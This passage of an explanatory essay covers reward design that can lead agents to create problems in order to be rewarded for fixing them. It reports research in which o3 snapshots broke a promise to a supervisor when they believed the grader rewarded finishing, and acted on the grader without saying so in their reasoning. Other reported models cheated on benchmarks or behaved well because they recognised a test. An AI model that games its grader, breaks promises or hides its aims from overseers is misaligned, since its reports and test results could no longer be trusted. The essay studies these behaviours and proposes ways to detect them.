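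*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to study how traits change in a population. In a simple form, a trait's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with reward. If the trait appears in a share p of episodes, and those episodes earn d more than the rest on average, the covariance is p(1 − p)d. With a bonus of 2, one loop in the alarm room earns 0.9 more than waiting. The covariance is then 0.225 if half of the episodes contain a loop, about 0.009 if 1 percent do, and 0 if none do. In the paper's simulations, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, traits that correlated negatively became less common, and a trait that never appeared could not change in frequency. An agent may therefore look harmless under a badly designed reward only because it hasn't yet found the loop.

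A behavior can also become more common without being rewarded itself. Agents that frequently press the switch will end real alarms sooner, so frequent pressing may spread even under the plain penalty. The same habit sets off alarms in a quiet room, so a count of needless alarms means little without a comparison to agents under the plain penalty.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

An agent that knows improvement earns a bonus can work out that failing first would increase its reward, so it doesn't have to find the loop by chance. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how far language models act on such knowledge. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers. This definition doesn't distinguish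 between wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else.

The researchers changed models' beliefs by training them on about 4,600 fictional memos, news articles and papers for each belief. They didn't put the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise a test. Most of the beliefs were about harmless points of programming style, such as whether to build a list in one line or with a loop.

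The first version of the method, which planted one belief at a time, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model that copies its grader's preference may do so only because it predicts that users share it.

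Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of A when the grader prefers A − share of A when the grader prefers B

A model that uses style A 70 percent of the time, whichever style the grader scores higher, has a gap of 0. If one copy uses A 90 percent of the time and the other uses it 30 percent of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points.

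The method produced sensible results for models whose aims the researchers already knew. They trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

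The main experiment used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more often, while gaps between the other parties changed little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

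| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. The early snapshot broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than it had before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The upward trend also varied between tasks, and we can't tell from one run without safety training how strong the effect is in released models. Still, the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn reward.

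Reading only the models' written reasoning would have missed some actions aimed at the grader. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that in tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of transcripts, then, the model took such actions without discussing the grader.

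#### Why varied training might make it worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

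If an agent trains for 1,000 episodes in one environment, it can practice a trick that works only there in all 1,000. If the designer spreads those episodes evenly over 100 environments, the agent can practice each such trick in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so the agent can still practice that in all 1,000, provided that practice in one environment carries over to the others. Varying the training to make an agent more reliable could therefore also make it better at finding a flaw in a reference-dependent reward. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because they follow one run over time rather than comparing varied with narrow training.

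### Five tests for an agent

Each of the following tests needs a control agent with the same network, environments and amount of training, but trained on the level reward alone. For a language model, both versions should start from the same base model. The designer needs to train each version several times, because runs with identical settings can turn out differently. Learning should be switched off during the tests, so that the agents don't pick up the tested behaviour from the tests themselves. The designer should score both agents by the level reward.

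#### Equal level reward, different gaps

The designer first offers the agent two alarms with the same total discounted penalty. The quieter one sounds at half volume for two steps, with a penalty of 0.5 on each, for a total of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 after discounting. The louder one sounds for one step, with a penalty of 0.95. An agent that has learned only the level reward has no reason to prefer either. But the louder alarm ends with a larger improvement, and a bonus equal to that improvement would have a discounted value of 0.86, compared with 0.41 for the quieter alarm.

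Both agents must have experienced both volumes in training, and the designer should swap the positions of the two options to rule out a preference for one side. If the agent prefers the louder alarm more strongly than the control does, the gap affects its choices. This preference doesn't yet count as contrast-seeking, because the agent gives up no level reward, and it may only reflect a valuation carried over from the options' training context, as in the experiments with people and starlings.

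#### Making and ending an alarm

Next, the designer leaves the agent in a quiet room with a working switch and counts the episodes in which it starts an alarm when doing so brings no other benefit. In separate episodes, someone else starts the alarm, and the designer counts the steps before the agent ends it. These episodes can reveal an agent that prolongs alarms without starting them. They also show whether the agent can use the switch. If it can't, a low count of needless alarms is uninformative.

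An agent might start alarms because it is clumsy or presses everything. To test for this, the designer can add a light that shows when the switch can start an alarm but not end it. The agent needs experience with the light in training. If it starts alarms in order to end them, it should leave the switch alone when the light is on, whereas a clumsy agent will probably press it as often as before.

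#### The price of an ending

A designer can vary the alarm's volume to measure how much level reward the agent will give up to switch it off. Suppose each noisy step reduces the level reward by L points and the training reward includes a bonus of 2 for switching the alarm off. A one-step alarm then adds 0.9 × (2 − L) to the agent's total, so an ideal learner starts alarms as long as L is below 2. The control should start none at any volume. If the trained agent stops starting alarms at L = 1.2, it will sacrifice at most 1.2 points of level reward to switch off one alarm.

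This test should include volumes at which the alarm carries only a very small penalty. An agent that leaves a loud alarm alone may still start a quiet one, and a designer who tests only the standard volume would miss this.

#### Lowering the reference

How to test whether an agent lowers its reference depends on where the reference comes from. If the reference is a running average, the designer can add a few unscored steps before scoring begins and see whether the agent makes them noisy. If it is a counterfactual that restarts on every step, the test must give the agent access to a timer that causes trouble later.

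For a model that earns a bonus for improving its answer, the designer can tell it on a random half of the questions that it will get a second attempt. An invented result shows how to read the scores:

| First answers correct | No second attempt | Second attempt to come | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the bonus | 70% | 63% | −7 points |
| Control | 69% | 67% | −2 points |

The control also does slightly worse when it expects another attempt, perhaps because it takes less care. The bonus accounts for the remaining 5 points. This comparison is more specific than Abbasloo and Cheng's check on first-answer accuracy because it isolates the effect of expecting a second attempt.

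#### An unfamiliar setting

Finally, the designer repeats the tests in a setting the agent hasn't seen, such as one with a leaking pipe and a valve instead of the alarm and switch. As before, the designer should first check that the agent can stop a leak somebody else has caused. An agent that has learned to create problems and solve them may then open the valve, while one that has only learned a habit with a particular switch may do nothing.

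For a language model, it matters whether the new setting looks like a graded task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on benchmarks but, like the ordinary model, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. A designer should therefore run the tests both with and without signs of grading. An agent that creates leaks only when it sees a score would pass a test without one, and a test with one would overstate how often it creates leaks in ordinary use.

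### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A designer trains an agent with a bonus for ending alarms and a control without it, then leaves each in a quiet room for 100 episodes. The first agent starts needless alarms in 12 episodes and the control in 3, a difference of 9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/100) ≈ 0.037

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 2 to 16 points. The bonus probably makes needless alarms more common, but the designer can't yet say whether the effect is slight or serious. With 400 episodes for each agent and the same rates, the margin would shrink to less than 4 points. A large effect, such as the looping of the maze agents with the progress-only bonus, doesn't require this much care.

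The calculation treats all 100 episodes as independent, but they may not be. If they come from ten training runs with ten episodes each, nine of the 12 alarms could come from a single run. The other nine runs would then have 3 alarms in 90 episodes, about the same rate as the control. In that case the bonus occasionally produces an agent that starts alarms nearly all the time, rather than making every agent slightly worse. More episodes from the same runs wouldn't show how often that happens, so the designer would need to train more agents.

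The loss also depends on how long the alarms last. If each alarm in the extra 9 episodes sounds for one step, the agent loses an average of 0.09 points per episode, without discounting. If each lasts ten steps, it loses 0.9. An agent that rarely starts alarms but lets them run can therefore lose more points than one that often starts short alarms.

The designer would test whether this is relief-seeking by checking the episodes with the warning light, in which the agent can't end the alarm. If the rate stays at about 12 percent in those episodes, the bonus has probably made the agent press more in general. If the rate falls to the control's 3 percent, the agent is starting alarms because it can end them.

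### What a pass leaves open

An agent that starts no needless alarms in 100 test episodes may still start them occasionally. If it does so in 3 percent of episodes, it has about a 5 percent chance of starting none in 100. Over a million episodes, the same rate would produce about 30,000 needless alarms. Further training can also change the result, because the agent may discover the loop later or become good enough at repairs that it gains more reward than it loses by causing a fault deliberately.

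A language model may pass because it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed the conflict between what the grader and the user wanted. One sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. GPT-5.5 also took the conflict for a test and wrote its code in the user's style. The first model passed a test of reward-seeking because it was seeking reward, so the most reward-seeking model could get the best score.

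A designer could test whether a trained agent seeks relief by adapting the method of planting beliefs through documents. One copy of the model would learn that its grader rewards the number of faults repaired while the service's owner wants no interruptions, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Both would then run a simulated service in which they could cause faults. If needless faults are common only in the first copy, the model is acting on its beliefs about reward. If they are equally common in both, a habit is more likely. The simulation would still have to look like ordinary work, since a model that suspects a test may behave well in both copies.

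Even a clear result leaves the agent's motive uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour, each with different risks. An agent that wants reward in the present episode and an agent that wants to avoid retraining might both cause faults while repairs earn a bonus, but behave differently once grading stops. Some readers took the late o3 snapshot discussed in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* for a model that only wanted reward in the current episode, and one of the researchers replied in a comment that they couldn't tell what it was.

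### Trading points against described pain

Measuring how much reward an agent will give up to end an alarm requires an agent that has experienced alarms of different volumes. With a language model, a designer can describe the alternatives instead. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) gave models choices in which either the option with the most points came with a pain penalty or a lower-scoring option came with a pleasure reward. They only described the pain and pleasure in the prompt, and they varied the intensity.

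Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one trade-off between points and pain or pleasure. They mostly chose points at low intensities, but beyond a certain intensity they mostly avoided the pain or chose the pleasure. Llama 3.1 405B's choices changed more gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity but tended to prefer points to pleasure.

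The switching point in this design is useful because it expresses a described condition in points. To study relief, a designer could compare two alarms of the same length and volume, one that stops before the session ends and one that is still sounding when it ends. Suppose a model accepts the first for 1 extra point and the second only for 4 (these figures are also invented). Having the alarm stop before the session ends is then worth 3 points to the model. A relief-seeking model would choose a session with an alarm that stops over a silent session that offers at least as many points. The model in this example isn't relief-seeking, because it accepts either alarm only for extra points.

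Another test is to make the alarm louder. If the model only dislikes the noise, it should choose the alarm less often as the volume rises. If it chooses the alarm more often because the silence afterwards would be a greater relief, dislike of noise can't explain the choice. Imitation could still explain it, since stories and psychology textbooks describe people who enjoy the end of pain, and a model can repeat that pattern without having learned it from a reward.

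Such an experiment therefore can't show by itself that a designer's reward made a model seek relief. To show that, the designer would have to give the same choices to the base model, a version trained with the bonus, and a control trained on the level reward alone. If the bonus moves the switching point further than the level reward does, the difference comes from the bonus and not from the model's pretraining text. Keeling and colleagues note that their question may bear on debates about whether language models can feel anything, but a switching point is weak evidence of feeling, since a one-line program that avoids any option with a stated pain above 5 would also have one.
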